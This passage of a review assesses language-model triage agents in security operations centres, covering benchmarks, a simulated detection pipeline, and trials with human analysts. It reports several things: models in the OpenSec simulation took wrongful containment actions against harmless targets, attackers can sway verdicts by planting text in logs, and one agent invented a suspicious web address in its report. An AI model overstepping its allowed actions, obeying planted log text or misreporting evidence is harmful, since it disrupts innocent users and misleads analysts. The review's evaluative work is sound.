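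The test used six artificial alerts. The rules' recall of 0.75 implies that four of these were real attacks, of which the rules caught three and the agent caught all four. Even a perfect score on four attacks is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true recall as low as 47%, and the precision figure depends on only two harmless alerts. Lazer and colleagues describe the agent as a minimal prototype, and it is useful for showing that such a system can run, but the test provides almost no evidence that the agent is better than rules.

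Larger tests have critics too. SentinelLABS's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* reviews four benchmarks, including Microsoft's ExCyTIn-Bench and Meta's CyberSOCEval, and argues that none measures what matters to defenders. SentinelLABS is the research team of SentinelOne, which competes with Microsoft in security software. The review's main objection is that the benchmarks split security work into separate questions, while analysts handle a queue of alerts, notice that several belong together, and decide when to stop or ask for help. None of the benchmarks measures how quickly a team detects or contains an attack.

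This objection also applies to ALERT-BENCH, although it was not among the four. Its agents judge each alert separately, with no memory of earlier ones. An analyst who had already seen fifty alerts from one web scan would recognise the fifty-first immediately, so the test makes part of the job harder than it is. It also leaves out much of what makes the job difficult, such as time pressure, missing logs and having to ask colleagues whether a change was planned.

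SentinelLABS also objects that language models write the questions or grade the answers in all four benchmarks, and that the same company, either the benchmark's publisher or a model vendor, is often behind both the evaluating model and the models being tested. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade answers, including those from other OpenAI models. They checked its grades by hand and found them reliable enough to use. Their software can also grade answers by exact text match. ALERT-BENCH avoids the problem because it compares each verdict with the labels in the recording.

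Later results undermine another of SentinelLABS's arguments, that general reasoning ability does not transfer well to security investigations. SentinelLABS cited the early best score of 0.368 on ExCyTIn-Bench, which general-purpose models have since raised by almost two thirds. The reasoning model o3 also scored well above GPT-4.1, a model of about the same age that does not reason at length before answering. General progress evidently helps with this kind of task, although a high score is weak evidence of how an agent would perform in a particular SOC.

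Elastic has developed a test that meets some of these objections, though not in response to them. The test places an artificial intrusion in a working copy of Elastic's security product and gives each model 21 tasks, from assessing an alert to opening a case and contacting the person on call. The tools are real, so a model can actually open a case. Graders see the answer and a record of every tool call, but not the model's name. A model that gives a plausible verdict without making the necessary searches can score at most 6 out of 10.

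This would expose an agent that closes an alert without looking for evidence, which a count of right answers can miss. Elastic also found that the best model for one task was often not the best for another, so a SOC should test a model on the job it will do. But all 21 tasks concern the same real intrusion, so an agent that called every alert malicious would get every verdict right. The test therefore cannot measure how many harmless alerts an agent would send to analysts.

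## A simulated comparison of rules, combined signals and model triage

Testing each job separately doesn't show how the jobs affect one another. For example, a triage model may wrongly dismiss fewer real attacks if it gets better alerts from the detector. In November 2026, Canale tested the whole chain, from signatures that match one event at a time to triage by Google's Gemini 4, on a single stream of simulated events. This appears to be the only public study that puts signatures and a current language model in the same pipeline.

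### The company, the attacks and the measure

The simulated company has 200 employees, 343 workstations, and 23 services running on 166 machines. Its 35 log sources cover logins, code reviews, database reads, network connections and the programs that start on each machine. Canale generated ten versions of the company, or "worlds", each lasting 36 hours. The detectors spend the first 12 hours learning what is normal, and only attacks after that count.

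The logs contain 26 types of attack. Some misuse a person's account, which might connect from Zurich and then, 40 minutes later, from São Paulo. Others misuse a service, which might suddenly read ten to thirty times its usual amount of data. In the rest, a program does something a service never should, such as opening files that hold credentials. Eighteen types leave traces in only one layer of the company's systems, and eight leave them in two or three.

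Canale also simulated harmless activity that resembles an attack. For example, nightly backups copy large amounts of data, and engineers repairing an outage use emergency privileges that an intruder would also want.

The main measure is recall within ten false alarms a day. Canale sorts a detector's alerts from most to least suspicious, goes down the list until false alarms exceed ten a day, and calculates the share of attacks caught by then. An attack counts as caught if at least one alert contains one of its events. This holds every method to the same limit on false alarms. But setting the cut-off requires knowing afterwards which alerts were false, so the measure gives the best a detector could have done within that limit.

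### How two weak signals become one alert

Many attacks leave several faint traces and no conclusive one. A common remedy is to keep a running risk score for each person, machine or service and to raise an alert only when the score gets high enough. In Canale's version, every match of a rule and every anomaly is a signal with a score *s* between 0 and 1. Signals from rules that fire often count for less. If a rule fires *f* times a day, the signal's weight is

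*weight = s ÷ (1 + f ÷ 10)*

and the risk score changes to

*new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − weight)*

The second formula treats each weight as an independent probability that the signal came from an attack, and calculates the probability that at least one of the signals did. The weights are not real probabilities, and Canale found that the scores are useful for ranking alerts but poorly calibrated.

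Suppose an employee's account logs in from an unknown device (the numbers here are invented). The signal has a score of 0.9 and its rule fires five times a day, so its weight is 0.9 ÷ 1.5 = 0.6, and the employee's risk rises from 0 to 0.6. An alert requires a risk of at least 0.7, so none is sent yet. Soon afterwards, the account opens sensitive tools at an hour when the employee never works. This signal has a score of 0.6 and its rule fires twice a day, so its weight is 0.5. The risk is now 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and an analyst gets an alert.

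If the second rule fired 90 times a day, its weight would be only 0.06 and the risk would stop at 0.62. Risk also halves every six hours, so if the second signal had come six hours after the first, the risk would have reached only 0.65. A patient attacker can therefore stay below the threshold. A longer half-life would make this harder, but it also increases false alarms. When Canale raised the half-life from one hour to 24, false alarms rose from about 10 to 120 a day.

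The best-performing version also links people, devices, services and data that appear in the same events. For example, a signal about a laptop adds 40% of its weight to everything linked to the laptop, including its owner. Anything linked to more than 150 others passes no weight on, because a shared service would otherwise spread suspicion across the company.

### Rules against combined signals

These are the averages over the ten worlds:

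| Method | Attacks caught | False alarms a day | Attacks caught within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures for single events | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Rules with counts and look-ups | 69% | 4,310 | 0% |
| The same rules, tuned | 60% | 62 | 52% |
| Anomaly detection | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Combined signals, tuned rules | 63% | 11 | 63% |
| Combined and linked signals, tuned rules | 71% | 19 | 71% |

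The signatures' 0% recall within the budget makes rule-based detection look worse than it is. The 29 single-event signatures had no exceptions for harmless activity, and no SOC would leave them that way. The tuned rules are also signatures in the broad sense. They can check whether an employee is on call or count failures over ten minutes, and they skip people and machines whose harmless activity triggered them during the first 12 hours. Tuning raised recall within the budget from 0 to 52%, and combining signals added 11 to 19 points. Most of the gain therefore came from ordinary rule maintenance, which fits Teuwen and Zambon's finding that much of the noise in a SOC comes from how people write particular rules.

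Some of the extra 11 to 19 points may also come from the anomaly detector's signals. The combined versions received these along with the signals from the rules, while the tuned rules worked alone.

The discount for rules that fire often is the most valuable part of the formula. With untuned rules, adding up the scores caught 2% of attacks within the budget. The risk formula caught 10% without the discount and 49% with it. On seven test worlds, a conventional model that learned from labelled attacks how to weigh the signals caught 59%, compared with 45% for the hand-written formula. However, few organisations have enough labelled attacks to train such a model.

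Links between people and machines help mainly with attacks that cross systems. Within the budget, they raised recall from 62% to 81% on those attacks and from 63% to 66% on the others.

Canale also removed the benefit of hindsight by choosing cut-offs on three worlds and applying them to the other seven. Recall stayed within a point for the combined signals and fell by eight points for the tuned rules. However, each combined version exceeded ten false alarms a day in two to four of the seven worlds. Canale also grouped all alerts about one person or machine within 24 hours into a case file. When analysts open only the ten most suspicious files each day, combining signals beats tuning the rules only if the signals are linked. Analysts find 46% of attacks with linked signals, 21% with unlinked ones and 25% with tuned rules.

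Growth in staff and traffic is a problem for every method. When both increased tenfold, one of the combined versions fell from 62% to 32% within the same budget, because each attack competed with ten times as much harmless activity. Computing cost per event hardly changed.

### An independent test of combined signals

Nobody else appears to have published a comparison of the whole chain, but Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested the step that combines signals. They ranked the alerts in eight datasets by five simple properties, such as the severity assigned by the rule's author and how many different rules had fired on the same machine within an hour. They then combined the five into one score, choosing the weights for each dataset using the other seven.

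The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen real alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 means the ranking is no better than random. The combined score averaged 0.92, against 0.72 for severity alone. In the dataset with the lowest share of real alerts (44 of 9,186), a team that reviewed the top 10% of alerts would have found 43 of the 44 with the combined score and about 29 with severity alone.

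One dataset came from a real company, where the researchers staged an attack among 44 servers in normal use. The combined score ranked those alerts almost perfectly, while ranking them by severity did no better than chance. This result is better evidence than Canale's simulation is that combining signals can work amid real activity, though it covers one company and one attack.

The software scored each alert using both earlier and later alerts, which delays scoring by about half an hour for a one-hour window. When Uetz and colleagues restricted it to earlier alerts, the average fell to 0.75. They call the loss manageable, but 0.75 is hardly better than the average from sorting by severity.

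They also found that ranking alerts by rarity alone, with those from seldom-seen rules first, was no better than chance. That seems to contradict Canale, whose formula relies on discounting frequent rules. The datasets probably explain much of the difference. In several of Uetz's recordings, the attack produced a flood of alerts, so the rules it triggered were the common ones. Most of Canale's attacks triggered fewer alerts. The discount could therefore hide a noisy scan like the one in ALERT-BENCH. A team that uses it should also count how many alerts arrive in a short time, which was one of the better properties in Uetz's test.

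### Gemini as the triager

For the triage tests, Canale used two-day worlds with late logs, a reorganisation and a holiday, so that harmless anomalies were common. In the first world, combined signals without links or tuned rules found 39 of 73 attacks. A language model then received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and some background, such as the employee's role and usual hours. The model could close an alert by calling it benign with a stated confidence of at least 0.7.

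| Triage | Attacks that still had an alert, of 73 | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 32.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 4 | 27 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4 as an agent with search tools | 30 | 9.3 |

Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms when they judged alerts without tools. But Flash-Lite, the smaller one, also closed every alert for 17 of the 39 detected attacks, and Gemini 4 did so for 12. These are counts of whole attacks, whereas Tsegai and colleagues counted wrongly closed alerts.

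By Canale's figures, cutting the original list off at ten false alarms a day, without any model, would have left 30 attacks with an alert. That matches the result of the agent with search tools, which made 300 model calls in two days. The cut-off is chosen with hindsight, but a triage model should at least beat it before anyone pays for the model.

### Limits on what the model may close

Canale then built a complete pipeline with linked signals, tuned rules and a fixed policy around the model. Rare and severe signals go straight to analysts, as does any alert with a risk of 0.9 or more. Gemini 4 judges the rest but can close an alert only with a stated confidence of at least 0.9.

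In three simulated worlds with 209 attacks, the detectors found 127 (61%) at 17.8 false alarms a day. Adding Gemini 4 reduced the false alarms to 5.8 a day and lost none of the 127. However, the model's decision mattered for only 25 of these attacks, because the other 102 would have reached analysts regardless. With a sample of 25, the true loss rate could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. In three more worlds, generated after Canale had finalised the design, Gemini 4 lost four attacks and the pipeline kept 57% of the attacks, again at 5.8 false alarms a day.

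Even in the first three worlds, Gemini 4 wrongly closed 109 alerts that contained attack events, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. Linking signals produces this redundancy because it spreads suspicion to everyone and everything an attack touches. The redundancy also creates work for analysts, who would open an average of 4.3 case files for each detected attack.

Canale's detailed results show that the detectors were mainly responsible for keeping the attacks, although the conclusion credits the fixed policy. With the same linked signals and no limits, Gemini 4 kept 59% of attacks at 3.3 false alarms a day. The limits saved four of the 209 attacks and added 2.5 false alarms a day. The quality of the alerts had a much larger effect. In the first world, Gemini 4 kept 37% of attacks when it triaged the simpler combined signals and 67% in the complete pipeline, with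 3.3 false alarms a day in both cases. Limits mattered more for a weaker model with weaker input. When Canale applied them to Flash-Lite in the earlier test, lost attacks fell from 17 to 11.

The model also adds little on the study's main measure. Without any model, the complete pipeline's detectors catch about 61% of attacks within ten false alarms a day in the first three worlds and 57% in the fresh ones, the same as with Gemini 4. The model does reduce false alarms from as many as ten a day to about six, without anyone having to find the ideal cut-off. That may well be worth about a dollar a day in model calls, but it is a much smaller benefit than the drop from 4,640 to 5.8 suggests.

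Attackers can sway the model's verdict by writing text into the logs, which is another reason to decide in advance which alerts the model may close.

The simulated two-day worlds contain about 49 attacks a day, far more than a company of 200 people would face. If the company faced one attack a month and false alarms stayed at 5.8 a day, analysts would review nearly 290 false alarms for every attack the pipeline found.

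### Attacks of unfamiliar types

Canale wrote 16 of the 26 attack types before finalizing the rules and their exceptions, and the other ten afterwards. In the first three worlds, the complete pipeline caught 113 of 128 attacks of the earlier types (88%) but only 14 of 81 of the later ones (17%). The rates in the fresh worlds were similar, at 84% and 19%.

The missed attacks never produced an alert for Gemini 4 to read, so it neither caused this drop nor could repair it. Rules that fitted the earlier attacks too closely explain at most part of the drop, because six of the ten later types leave traces that the pipeline's detectors were poorly equipped to pick up, such as regular contact with an outside server or bulk reads recorded in a single database log. Someone had to notice this gap before it could be narrowed. When Canale added a measure of normal volume for each user, table and hour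 of the day, the pipeline found 29 of 39 bulk-transfer attacks that it had previously missed in the ten original worlds, with no extra false alarms.

A general model may do better on unfamiliar attacks if it reads the events themselves. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) inserted text from seven families of web attack into real requests recorded on 692 websites. A fast model had to either close each request or pass it on for closer review, and it could pass on no more than 5% of the harmless ones. For each test, the researchers left one family out of all training and tuning.

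ModernBERT, a small language model fine-tuned on the other six families, forwarded only 50% to 81% of requests that tried to reach files outside a website's folders. It forwarded nearly all of them when its training included that family. Two commercial models, Jev and Clef, had no training on this traffic and forwarded at least 97.6% of the requests in every family.

A 5% limit would still allow 50,000 escalations per million harmless requests, so the next stage would also have to be automated. At a limit of 0.1%, Jev escalated 82% to 97% of the attacks in each family, and Clef 68% to 91%. The attack collections are public, so both models may have been trained on them. Kisielewicz and colleagues partly addressed this by testing exploits published after the models' release. Jev escalated all nine and Clef four of five, but these samples are small. Jev also escalated 37% of exploit requests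 in which the researchers had replaced the attack with harmless values, so it was evidently reacting in part to the general form of the request.

Even so, these results are the best evidence so far that a general model can recognise attacks its operator has no examples of. They apply to web requests, which contain readable text. An attack made up of ordinary database reads at an unusual hour may be much harder to recognise from a single event.

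### Fine-tuning a triage model

An organisation that cannot send its logs to Google might train its own small model. Canale fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on alerts from ten other worlds. The model was first trained on correct answers, then with reinforcement learning, which rewarded good answers it produced itself.

When the training data covered every attack type, reinforcement learning helped, reducing the share of attack alerts that the model wrongly closed from 27% to 16%. Flash-Lite, without fine-tuning, closed 45%. The results were very different when Canale left the ten later types out of training:

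| Training | Familiar attack alerts wrongly closed | Held-out attack alerts wrongly closed |
|---|---|---|
| One pass through correct answers | 11% | 36% |
| Two passes | 2% | 13% |
| One pass, then reinforcement learning (six runs) | 14–34% | 43–86% |

Reinforcement learning made the model close more alerts of every kind, including false alarms. Canale suspects the cause was the reward scheme described earlier, which favoured closing any alert with less than a 40% chance of being an attack. Two runs with a larger penalty for closing alerts about real attacks gave mixed results.

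In the complete pipeline, the one-pass model missed 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict. A model trained with reinforcement learning missed four, and the two-pass model missed none. But the two-pass model left 10.2 false alarms a day, about as many as the detectors alone would produce with a well-chosen cut-off.

Reinforcement learning worked better in CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, which describes a 30-billion-parameter model for alerts from real Windows computers. The company used four training stages, including reinforcement learning, to teach the model to reason before giving a verdict. At a confidence level where 98% of closures were correct, the model could close 65% of false alarms, compared with 22% for a version that answered directly. A separate program estimates the chance that each verdict is right, an approach Canale recommends but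 did not test.

CrowdStrike sells the product, and its results do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning or cover attack types absent from training. The 98% rate means that one in 50 closed alerts was a real threat. At $10 per review, closing alerts without review would save money only if a missed threat cost less than $500 on average. The risk would be smaller in a queue where real threats were rarer than in the test data.

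### Automatic containment

Closing a real alert hides an attack, and acting on a false alarm can cut off an employee or stop a service. Canale compared automatic containment, which acts on the model's verdict, with a simulated analyst who reviews every alert.

| | Attacks contained | Median time to containment | Reviews a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 17 | 8.9 minutes | 6 |
| Analyst reviews every alert | 32 | 28.7 minutes | 76 |

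Automatic containment was three times as fast but stopped about half as many attacks. Two of its 16 daily actions targeted harmless activity. Whether the speed is worth it depends on the attack, since twenty minutes matter far more when someone is copying a customer database than when an intruder plans to stay for months. Canale would allow automatic action only in the few cases where confidence is high and a mistake would do little damage.

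A separate simulation, *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026), found more wrongful actions. It gave four models 40 incidents each. In each incident, an attacker began with a fraudulent email and went on to steal data, while the model searched logs and could isolate machines, block domains or reset accounts. GPT-5.2 took at least one wrongful action in 82.5% of incidents, DeepSeek 3.2 in 65%, Gemini 3 in 57.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 45%. All four identified the real threat when they acted, but they often acted against something harmless as well. Each model took fewer than 55% of its actions after checking trustworthy evidence about the target.

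These models are about a year old. The instructions listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged the models to use the tools. Barnes did not penalise a model for letting the attacker continue, so a model that never acted would have had no wrongful actions. The figures measure how often these models acted too broadly, not whether a SOC would have been better off without them.

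Commercial products have begun to limit automatic action much as Canale's policy does. Google, for example, pairs agents with fixed playbooks, but *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* (Ramsey and Chakravarty, 2026) gives no error rates for the actions the software takes by itself.

### Simulated logs and real ones

Canale, the study's only author, designed the architecture it tests and wrote the attacks, the harmless activity and the detectors, so the detectors may suit these attacks better than they would suit attacks on a real company. The simulation also assumes nearly ideal records, in which every system keeps logs and the company knows who owns each device. When Canale withheld the list of devices, one combined version produced 64% more false alarms. However, the ranking of methods held when employees' activity varied as much as in outside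 data, and Canale has published the code and results.

The detectors did much worse on real logs. Los Alamos National Laboratory has released 58 days of login records that include logins by a team hired to imitate attackers. Even with 100 false alarms a day, Canale's pipelines detected the team in only one alert, which covered 19 of 169 cases, and only after Canale added a neural network as another source of signals. The records come from one log source and lack the tables that connect people with devices, so the pipelines had little to combine. The anomaly detector flagged new pairs of users and machines 32,000 times a day, and the intruders' logins looked like the rest.

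In recordings of a single real machine, made for a US defence research programme, linked signals detected all three labelled attacks within minutes but produced 109 false alarms a day. No method detected any of the attacks when limited to ten false alarms a day.

Canale's ranking reversed on a third outside dataset, which contains another group's simulated insider attacks. With at most ten false alarms a day, plain anomaly detection caught 53% of the attacks, linked signals caught 47%, and the version that most heavily discounts frequent rules caught 30%. Canale did not run the signatures on any of the outside logs, because the rules fit only the simulated company's log format. In this study, the evidence that combined signals outperform tuned rules therefore comes only from the simulated company.

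## Experiments with human analysts

The benchmarks and simulations so far mostly test a model on its own. Many SOCs let a model recommend a verdict and rely on an analyst to catch its mistakes. To test whether analysts catch these mistakes, researchers give them alerts with known answers, show some of the analysts a model's verdict, and compare the results.

Analysts also make mistakes without a model. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 full-time analysts six cases from their own SOC, with 30 minutes for all six and no AI tools. The analysts gave the right verdict in 60 of 72 answers (83%). They recognised the two real security problems 19 times out of 24. Only 22 of the 72 answers had both the right verdict and a correct explanation. In one case, 11 analysts correctly dismissed an alarm about ordinary developer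 traffic, but only one correctly explained why it was harmless.

*SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of investigation agents, reports a slightly higher rate for tier-2 analysts, who catch 85–90% of real attacks under time pressure, but its only source for this is unspecified operational data. It is therefore fairer to compare a model with a person who misses one attack in ten, or even one in five, than with a person who misses none.

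### Microsoft's phishing trial

The most informative trial of a triage agent comes from Microsoft, which sells the agent. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) had 167 outside security analysts each judge 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. The emails came from a random sample of 93, of which experts had judged 11 malicious. Participants could examine screenshots, the text, the links and safe copies of attachments. They earned $35 to $85 depending on speed and accuracy, and received four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one.

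Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- *Control* (52 people) worked through the emails in random order, without the agent.
- *Aware* (56) saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, and received the emails it called malicious first.
- *Blind* (59) received the emails in the same order as Aware, but did not know that an agent had sorted them.

The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted two errors in each queue for the analysts to catch. One harmless email was labeled malicious, and one malicious email was labeled harmless, with a plausible explanation that fitted its content. These errors lowered the agent's precision and recall to 80%, close to Microsoft's internal measurements. Bono told the Aware group that 80% of the malicious verdicts and 95% of the harmless ones were right.

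In the main result, Aware analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of their time as Control analysts, given an agent that makes no errors and a queue in which 12% of emails are malicious. If the agent is 80% accurate, the gain falls to 5.0 times, which is probably the most realistic estimate. If the agent is 80% accurate and 20% of emails are malicious, the gain is 3.1 times, the case that Bono calls pessimistic.

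Bono calculated the gain in these figures by counting only participants' time and answers for the emails the agent had flagged. The participants had reviewed all 25 emails, whereas Microsoft's product closes the ones it clears. In the original sample, an analyst has to read eight or nine emails for each malicious one, but a perfect filter would leave only the malicious ones.

Bono applied the same calculation to the Blind group to separate the effect of this filtering from that of the agent's advice. Filtering accounted for 83% of the gain, and seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations accounted for the other 17%. A conventional classifier with the same accuracy would also have provided the gain from filtering, but the trial did not include one.

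Bono also reports a 77% gain in accuracy, measured by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The Control group found 79% of the malicious emails, but only 42% of the emails it flagged were malicious. Its F1 score averaged 0.53. With a perfect agent, the Aware group scored 0.93. That group's precision was automatically 100%, because its analysts had no harmless emails left to flag by mistake.

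With the planted errors, the score was 0.77. The agent alone, with 80% precision and recall, would have scored 0.80. Analysts rejected almost half of its wrong accusations but also 12% of its correct ones, so by this measure their review made the result slightly worse.

### When the agent cleared a malicious email

The trial's most worrying result concerns the malicious emails that carried a verdict of harmless. Almost half of the analysts who saw that verdict missed the attack:

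| Type of email | Analysts' mistake | Aware | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent flagged it | Called it harmless | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, agent flagged it | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, agent cleared it | Called it malicious | 14% | 35% |
| Malicious, agent cleared it | Called it harmless | 46% | 17% |

The differences for flagged emails are small enough to be due to chance. Aware analysts also spent 53% more time on malicious emails than Control analysts did. The paper's timing table appears to mix units, so only its percentages are usable. Bono concludes that analysts did not "rubber stamp" the agent's malicious verdicts, which seems right. But they did defer to the agent when it cleared an email, which prevented many false alarms but made them much more likely to miss an attack.

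This looks like automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. But some of the deference may have been sensible. If the agent clears 1,000 emails and 50 of them are malicious, as Bono told the participants to expect, an analyst with Control's error rates would call about 42 of those 50 malicious, along with about 330 of the 950 harmless ones. A cleared email that looks malicious to an average analyst therefore has only about an 11% chance of being malicious. Under the trial's scoring, overruling the agent earned more points only if that chance was above 20%.

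An analyst trying to maximise the score could therefore have accepted every clearance that was not obviously wrong. That would be a mistake in a SOC where a missed attack costs thousands of times as much as a review. The trial cannot show how much analysts would defer with those stakes.

The order of the emails may also have contributed. The Aware group always saw the cleared emails after the flagged ones, when they may have been tired or expecting harmless mail. The Control group saw all the emails in random order. The Blind group's miss rate would help separate the effect of order from that of the verdict, but Bono's comparison of errors omits that group.

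Each participant saw only one wrongly cleared email, so the percentages represent about 26 misses among 56 Aware analysts and 9 among 52 in Control. The malicious emails all came from the same set of 11, and the agent had originally recognised every one, so they contained signs of an attack that a model could find. Emails that the agent actually misses may also be harder for people to recognise, in which case human review would catch fewer of the agent's mistakes than the trial suggests.

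### Whether to review what the agent clears

Bono infers that analysts should not review emails the agent has cleared, because they mostly agree with the agent and the reviews take time. But the same data support the conclusion that human review is a weak safeguard against wrong clearances and that a SOC should not count on it.

Applying the trial's error rates to 1,000 reported emails helps test both conclusions. If 120 of the emails are malicious and the agent has 80% precision and recall, it flags 96 malicious and 24 harmless emails, and clears 24 malicious and 856 harmless ones.

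| Policy | Malicious emails caught, of 120 | Harmless emails wrongly flagged, of 880 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts review everything, without the agent | 99 | 311 |
| Agent decides alone | 96 | 24 |
| Analysts review only flagged emails | 84 | 13 |
| Analysts review everything and see all verdicts | 97 | 133 |
| Analysts review everything but see verdicts only on flagged emails | 104 | 313 |

Bono is right that reviewing the emails the agent cleared is expensive. When analysts can see the agent's verdicts, they find only 13 more malicious emails in 880 extra reviews, or one per 68 reviews, and raise 120 more false alarms. At $10 a review, this pays only if a missed email costs more than about $680, before counting the work that the false alarms cause. For much ordinary phishing, it is reasonable to let the agent close emails without review.

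But Bono also calls the protection from these reviews minimal, which is too strong. The 13 emails are more than half of the 24 that the agent wrongly cleared, and finding them raises the share of attacks caught from 70% to 81%. For alerts where a miss could cost far more than $680, the trial supports hiding the agent's verdict from analysts more than it supports skipping the review. Without the verdict, analysts would catch about 20 of the 24, but they would also wrongly flag about 300 harmless emails.

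It would take less work to have analysts check a random sample of cleared emails without seeing the verdicts, and a senior colleague confirm what they flag. This would catch few attacks directly, but the SOC could estimate how often its agent is wrong. The error rate may be high for other kinds of alert, as it was in Canale's simulation.

### Automation bias in other professions

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine, where experiments show how much it can vary. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced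 radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

Other experiments found smaller effects. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy followed wrong AI advice on an easy identification task about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the general public. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave up a correct judgement for a wrong AI answer in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right, so the 7% is not comparable with the 46% in Bono's trial.

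People may resist bad advice better when they know the work and care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. The evidence was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job. Analysts protecting their own organisation might therefore do better than Bono's participants, who were judging another company's emails for a small payment.

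The way analysts' work is set up could cancel out that advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if correcting it took extra effort. In a SOC, rejecting a model's judgment that an alert is harmless usually takes extra effort, because the analyst has to start an investigation instead of closing the ticket.

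### Other trials of security assistants

*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a small study by researchers at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, tested people on network traffic instead of email. The 24 participants studied or researched cybersecurity but were not professional analysts. Each judged two traffic samples alone and then two with help from GPT-4. With that help, recall rose from 59% to 75% and precision from 73% to 78%. GPT-4 alone had a recall of 50%, so people and the model together found more attacks than either did alone.

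Participants corrected 14 wrong answers after good advice from the model, but gave up five right answers after bad advice. They always worked alone first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. In a parallel phishing test with 34 people, participants were more likely to follow the model's advice when it was worded confidently.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports larger gains for Dropzone AI's agent. The Alliance, an industry association, randomly assigned 148 people to investigate two simulated alerts with or without the agent. Those with the agent were 45% faster on one alert and 61% faster on the other. Dropzone is a corporate member of the Alliance and supported the project, but the Alliance says the company had no influence on the content.

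The headline claim of 22–29% higher accuracy does not match the underlying scores given in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), which are 97% against 86% on the first alert and 85% against 81% on the second. Those are relative gains of about 13% and 5%. The two sets of figures may measure accuracy differently. The study also covered only alerts that needed a person to confirm a malicious finding, so it cannot show whether analysts would notice that the agent had dismissed an attack.

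Microsoft's earlier trials are now mainly of historical interest because they tested chat assistants built on much older models. By early 2024, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues) had found that an assistant made people faster and more accurate at tasks such as summarising incidents. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) puts the gain for 149 novices at 26% in speed and 7% in accuracy, and notes that Microsoft was evaluating its own product in an unblinded test. Later Microsoft trials, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) and *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025), concerned IT administration, not intrusion detection.

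Microsoft has a commercial interest in these results. Its brochure *Delivering a Unified, AI-First Defense* cites randomised trials as evidence that its security agents deliver immediate value.

### A companion tested on real tickets

Two studies from the University of South Florida, with funding from the US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research, used real work instead of prepared tasks. Two doctoral researchers joined a university security operations center as tier-1 analysts and built an agent that searches the logs, looks up addresses and drafts the report that analysts normally write. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, presented at a workshop in February 2026, describes a first test in which Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou used the agent themselves on eight tickets. They handled each ticket once by hand and once with the agent, and report that the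 agent saved about 40% of the time.

In the published times, the agent reduced the total time spent on tickets by 36%, but the saving depended heavily on whether the researchers worked a ticket by hand or with the agent first. It was 56% when they had already worked the ticket by hand, but only 4% when they used the agent first. First attempts, which avoid this order effect, took an average of 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 with the agent, a saving of 37%, but the two averages come from different sets of four tickets. The researchers also acknowledge that they had built the tool and knew how to use it.

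One ticket shows how review can help. The agent mistook a web request for a database attack and recommended isolating the machine. When the researcher told it to check the actual traffic, the agent found a request for an ordinary image whose file name had triggered the rule.

The follow-up, *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), gave the agent to six experienced analysts who were not on the research team. Between late April and July 2026, they chose to use it on 108 live tickets. They reused at least part of its draft on 91% of the tickets but kept its verdict on 67%. Three regular users estimated that it saved them roughly 30–50% of their time.

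The researchers say these results seem to ease the concern that analysts trust AI too much. The analysts did not accept all of the agent's verdicts, but nearly all of their changes made the verdict less severe. In all seven outright conflicts, the agent had called a ticket malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. Of the 40 tickets that the agent called uncertain, analysts closed 26 as benign. Fifteen of those 26 involved a tunnelling service that is unremarkable on a campus where students run their own devices.

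Analysts raised the severity only twice, both times from "uncertain". The published counts imply that they agreed with the agent on all 38 tickets it called benign. All 38 may have been harmless, but nobody independently checked, so the study is no evidence that analysts would notice if the agent wrongly called a ticket benign. Its results are consistent with Bono's finding that people question an agent's malicious verdicts more readily than its benign ones.

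Some errors are also hard to see in a finished report. On one ticket, the agent made up a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from.

### How the agent presents its reasons

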